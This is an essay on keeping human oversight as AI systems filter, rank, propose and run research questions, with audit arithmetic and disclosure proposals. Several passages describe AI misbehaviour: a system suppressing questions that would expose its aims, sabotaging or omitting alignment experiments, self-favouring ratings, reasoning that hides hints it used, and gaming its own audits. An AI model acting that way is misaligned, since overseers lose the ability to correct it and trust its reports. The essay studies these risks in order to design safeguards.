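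Leech and colleagues point out that the October results also include 90 of the problems on ProofAtlas's AI-ranked top 500. The overlap doesn't show that OpenAI used the list, since any collection of famous problems would share many entries with it. But a company could easily pass problems from a ranking like this straight to a model. AI would then have chosen the questions, by predicting what people find important, as well as answered them, and no person would have decided that they were worth asking.

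## Human oversight when AI helps set research agendas

People can hand part of the work of setting a research agenda to an AI and keep the rest. If Braverman is right that a machine can't decide what matters to people, they must at least be able to see what the AI has done and reverse it. How easily they can do this depends on which part they have handed over.

### Five degrees of delegation

| What the AI does | What people can still see | What people can still overrule |
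| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters questions | The questions it kept, and the rejected ones if they go looking | Any rejection they come across |
| Ranks questions | The whole list, though few will read far down it | The order, by choosing something lower down |
| Proposes questions | The proposals, but not what the AI failed to think of | Any proposal, and they can add their own |
| Allocates effort | Where the time and money went, if the system keeps records | The budget, usually after the AI has spent some of it |
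| Runs the whole cycle | The results, and as much of the record as they have time to read | The original aim, and whether to continue |

Filtering hides more than ranking does, though it sounds like the most modest of these jobs. A filter shows only the questions that passed, while a ranking of 10,000 questions shows where each one placed. In practice the two are much the same if nobody reads past the 500th question.

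The bigger change comes when the AI allocates effort. If an AI only filters, ranks or proposes questions, research starts only when a person acts on its output. Once it controls a budget, the work goes ahead unless somebody stops it. An AI that runs the whole research cycle also judges its own answers and uses them to choose the next questions. Someone who objects to the questions in the tenth round may then have to trace them back to a choice made in the second.

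### Where current practice stands

Existing systems cover all five degrees, mostly on a small scale. FAR filters, ProofAtlas ranks and MECA proposes. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested decided how to spend their time and money, although people had given them the question. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI came close to automating the whole cycle with a system that generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. One of the three papers that Sakana submitted to a machine-learning workshop passed peer review. But people had chosen the workshop, and therefore the broad topic, and had selected which three papers to submit.

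In everyday work, people have kept more control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Most programming isn't research, though, and stronger models have come out since.

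In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the quantity as how much of this work AI itself performs, which is different from how many of the questions AI chooses. Claude could lead a project after a person had chosen its question, so we can't tell from the 26% figure who set the agenda. Claude's share of the choices may be much lower. To find out, Anthropic would have to count choosing a question as a separate task. The company also proposes to measure how it divides its computing power, which could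 reveal more about its agenda if the categories were fine enough.

Some evidence suggests that AI is still worse at choosing research questions than at designing studies. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. That is a high standard, since few people could pick better questions than a leading researcher. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses according to which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

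People may also let an AI set their research agenda without deciding to. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* points out that daily research is largely a series of decisions about what to do next. A researcher who accepts the AI's suggestion at twenty steps in a row may end up working on a question that only the AI chose and that nobody was asked to approve, even though each suggestion was easy to reject.

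### Auditing a filter

Suppose an AI keeps 500 of 10,000 questions and people read only those. They may be delighted with all 500 and still have no idea what they have lost. So they also draw 300 of the 9,500 rejected questions at random, and find none worth pursuing. If a share p of the rejected questions is good, the chance of this happening is:

chance of finding none = (1 − p)^300

If people check a random sample of 300 of the 9,500 rejected questions and find no good ones, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the rejected questions are good. If the share were 1%, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a larger share would make it even lower. But 1% of 9,500 is still 95 questions.

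Whether 95 is a lot depends on how many good questions the filter kept. If 50 of the 500 it kept are good, it could have rejected 95 of 145 good questions, or almost two-thirds. The audit's result is also consistent with a filter that rejected no good questions. To be equally confident that the filter rejected fewer than ten, people would have to check about 2,500 rejected questions, more than a quarter of the total rejected, and find no good ones.

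The calculation also assumes that the people checking can recognise a good question. If they recognise only 60% of good questions, the upper limit rises from 95 to about 160. This is a realistic worry, since experienced researchers often disagreed about the proposals Baig and colleagues showed them.

### Narrower agendas

In 2026, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans published in *Nature* the largest study of AI's effect on the range of science. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and used a language model to identify those that relied on AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. To measure the range of topics, the team mapped the papers as points, with similar papers close together, and compared the spread of equal-sized samples. The range was about 4.6%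 narrower for papers that used AI than for those that didn't. Papers that built on the AI papers also cited one another 22% less.

So AI may help individual scientists while narrowing the range of topics that scientists study as a group. But the study covers decades in which AI mostly analysed data and had no part in choosing questions. Scientists whose subjects already had plenty of data were also more likely to adopt AI, so some of the difference may have existed without it. The six sciences in the study did not include mathematics.

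A 2024 experiment provides more direct evidence about AI proposals. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on a single topic, and only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. Today's models may produce more varied ideas. If they don't, 100 research groups that each took ten ideas from such a pool would pursue at most 200 different ideas, with an average of five groups on each, though every group might think its own list was varied.

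### Questions that suit machines

Some projects openly select for questions that AI can work on. *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* is a public list of open scientific problems run by MICDE, a computing institute at the University of Michigan. It accepts problems that are "machine-accessible", meaning that they could be answered by thinking and computing alone. Some need a better synthesis of existing data and theory, while others need a search through a huge number of possibilities using a model that scientists already trust. The Atlas leaves out problems that require new measurements, and every entry must state what an answer would look like and how to verify it.

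This is a reasonable way to find work for AI, and the Atlas doesn't present its entries as the most important questions in science. The drift would start if funders used such lists as agendas. MICDE, which models its list on the Erdős problems, says a good public list "creates a focal point" for attacking challenges. That focal point would draw effort away from other questions, including those that need a new telescope or a ten-year medical trial.

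Some drift toward questions AI can help answer makes sense even with a perfect judge, because a question becomes a better choice when AI makes it easier to answer. The drift becomes harmful if people start to treat other questions as unimportant, or stop training the people who do the experiments. AI would then eventually run out of new data to reason about.

### Models that learn from models' choices

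An AI judge that helps choose questions also helps choose its successor's training data. Nobody finds out what the rejected questions would have led to, so the successor can learn from approved questions that turned out badly but not from good questions that were rejected. Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 how a similar feedback loop can go wrong in predictive policing, using urn models like the one for fashion in research. Police find crime where a program sends them, and if the program uses those finds to choose where to send them next, one district can end up with nearly all the patrols even when crime rates are similar.

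Unusual questions would probably disappear first. Suppose they make up 10% of the candidates, and a judge keeps them half as often as ordinary ones. They then make up about 5% of what it keeps. If each new model learns to propose questions in the proportions kept in the previous round, and the judge filters them the same way, their share falls to about 0.35% after five rounds. These numbers are invented, but Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported a similar effect in a 2024 *Nature* paper, in which models trained repeatedly on other models' output lost the rare cases first. Later work found that keeping the original human data and adding each round's output to it largely prevents the damage. So developers have a good reason to keep old human choices in the training data, even though those choices have faults.

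Models can also pass on preferences through data that shows no visible sign of them. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before, though the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or a very similar base model. Developers often build a new judge from a model related to the old one, so reading the training examples may not be enough to find out which preferences the new judge has picked up.

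### Losing the people who can judge

Oversight requires people who can tell when the AI has chosen badly, and people may lose that skill without practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. The hospitals could measure this fall, but mathematicians who became worse at choosing questions might not notice for decades.

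AI could also help people learn to judge which research questions are worth asking. A doctoral student used to choose one or two questions and spend years finding out where they led. With AI answering some questions within hours, the student could choose fifty in a year and see which answers proved useful. That would be far more practice than mathematicians have had, provided the student chooses the questions.

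Universities will influence whether students get this practice. Harvard CMSA recommends that departments give credit for new questions and conjectures in hiring and promotion, and that mathematicians maintain ways to contribute that don't depend on AI. But the same report suggests that departments might, for now, accept research statements without future plans. This would help applicants whose plans AI may overtake within a month, but it would also remove one of the few occasions on which young mathematicians have to defend their choice of questions. Etingof and Gerovitch would rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, where a committee could at least ask why someone considers a question worth pursuing.

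### Agendas that serve someone else

Research funders can bias an agenda without falsifying anything. In a 2018 review of 36 studies, Alice Fabbri and colleagues found that corporate sponsors tend to favour questions about products they can sell. In nutrition, for example, this can mean more research on single ingredients and less on whole diets. An AI system could introduce the same bias on a larger scale if its developer trained it to favour questions that suit the company, or never noticed that it did. OpenAI is one of the Atlas's collaborators, and a list that excludes experiments suits a company that sells AI reasoning. There is no evidence that this has distorted the entries, and the Atlas describes itself as community-governed and not tied to any model.

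A system could also favour its own ends without planning or wanting to. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models tended to rate their own writing above other writing that people considered equally good. A model with this bias would favour research questions proposed by related models. A system with aims its developers didn't intend could do more harm by giving low ratings to the questions most likely to expose those aims.

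A skewed research agenda matters most in AI safety. An AI that judges research questions has no obvious stake in which areas of mathematics people study, but the systems studied in safety research may include that AI or its successors. Its developer also has a stake, because an awkward finding can delay a product. A neglected question about primes can wait ten years, but if nobody asks whether a model has a particular flaw, people may deploy the model, and even use it to build the next one, without knowing about the flaw.

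The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that rare cases of misalignment could compound as AI builds AI, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them." *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments, which test whether a system does what people intend. An AI that helps set the research agenda could also prevent such an experiment by leaving it off the agenda, which would be harder to detect than sabotage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself repeatedly without human oversight, because alignment remains uncertain. That oversight would have to cover which safety questions AI leaves out as well as how it answers the rest.

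### What each safeguard would catch

Random audits of rejected questions detect when a filter is losing many good questions of any kind, but they are poor at detecting a bias against one small subject. If 40 of the 9,500 rejected questions concern that subject, a sample of 300 will contain only one or two of them on average.

Counting by subject works better for this and requires no judgement of quality. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 questions concern flaws in the developer's own products. A filter that keeps 5% of everything should keep about 20 of them. If it keeps only five, the chance of getting so few by luck is less than one in 10,000. The questions might be worse than average, so people would still have to read some of them, but they would know which subject to check. They could also borrow a method from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical CVs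 under different names. They would give the judge the same safety question twice, once about its developer's model and once about a rival's, and compare the ratings. A capable judge might recognise such a test, so the pairs should look like ordinary submissions.

**Reserving effort for random choices** shows how rejected questions turn out, which audits can't do. It is an inefficient way to find good questions. If a programme picks 50 questions at random from a pile in which 1% are good, it will find an average of one good question every two rounds. But the results, including the failures, give the next judge training data that the last one didn't select. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a similar approach since 2013, choosing by lottery among eligible applications for one type of grant.

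Reserving some research effort for questions that people choose would probably turn up more good questions than a lottery would, and it would keep people in practice at choosing, but their choices would follow their own fashions. Competition for jobs and credit could also erode this reserve. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that mathematicians have a choice about whether and how to adopt AI, but a young mathematician doesn't have much of a choice if every successful applicant for a job has used it.

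**Several judges** can catch each other's mistakes if they make different ones. Suppose each of three judges rejects 20% of the good questions, and a question is kept if any judge picks it. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of the good questions are lost, but if all three make the same mistakes, the loss is still 20%. Language models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Replacing one of three models with a person would therefore probably help more than adding a fourth model. Keeping every question that any judge picks also means more reading, up to 1,500 questions if each of the three picks 500.

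When an AI publishes its reasons for choosing or rejecting research questions, people can catch errors of fact. If it rejects a question because somebody has already answered it, a specialist can check this in minutes. Published reasons are much less reliable for catching a hidden preference. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning acknowledged this only about a quarter of the time. That model is old, but the result is a reason not to treat a sensible explanation as proof of why an AI made its choice.

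None of these safeguards works for long if the AI being checked also runs them. A system that selects the audit sample or sorts the questions by subject could make its own record look better without changing any of its verdicts. People should at least draw the sample themselves, and they should save the full list of candidate questions before the AI sees it.

### Disclosure and the Advisory Group

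Outsiders can apply hardly any of these checks unless companies disclose what their systems considered. For mathematics, the most detailed proposal comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). In its recommendations of 29 September 2026, AGMAI asks laboratories to document how AI came to work on each problem they report as solved. It also asks laboratories that release many results at once to explain how they chose the problems and to report how many others of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve.

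Comparable difficulty matters because an overall success rate can hide differences between easier and harder problems. OpenAI's rate of roughly 9% in October could mean that the model solved 9% of problems at every level, or that it solved 300 of 1,000 easier problems (30%) and 72 of 3,000 harder ones (2.4%). Only a breakdown by difficulty would show how far the choice of problems had shifted towards those that suit machines.

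The group's other requests are mostly about letting people check and absorb the answers:

- A laboratory should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
- It should search the literature for related ideas and credit them, even if the model found them independently.
- It should formalise proofs as far as possible, and put the results in a repository that no AI company controls.
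- If nobody yet understands a result, the laboratory should help pay for the work of understanding it, but existing nonprofit institutions should decide which efforts get the money.

The last piece of advice protects the agenda most directly. A company that produces the answers and then chooses which workshops to fund would influence what mathematicians study next, even if it never told anyone what to work on. OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes about major AI results, but did not say in its October announcement who would select them. It followed some of the other advice by publishing estimates of computing costs, statistics on attempted problems and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. It put the papers in its own repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and said it was still exploring community-run alternatives.

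AGMAI's rules apply when a laboratory releases results, so they would not reveal an agenda that a company pursued in private, or one that produced nothing it wanted to publish. Outside evaluators with access to internal records could see more. Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

In one early attempt, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators see confidential evidence but kept the right to redact it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and had secured in advance the right to say whether its findings depended on anything redacted. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but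 they can't check the reasoning that relies on it.

A research agenda may be even harder to disclose than a list of results, because a company's next questions are among its most valuable secrets. A company could partly solve this problem by depositing its full list of candidate questions and the AI's verdicts with an outside body, then publishing them two years later, when most of the commercial value would have gone. This would be too late to stop a bad choice, but people could still learn from it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a company can withhold the record when its agenda would be hardest to defend.
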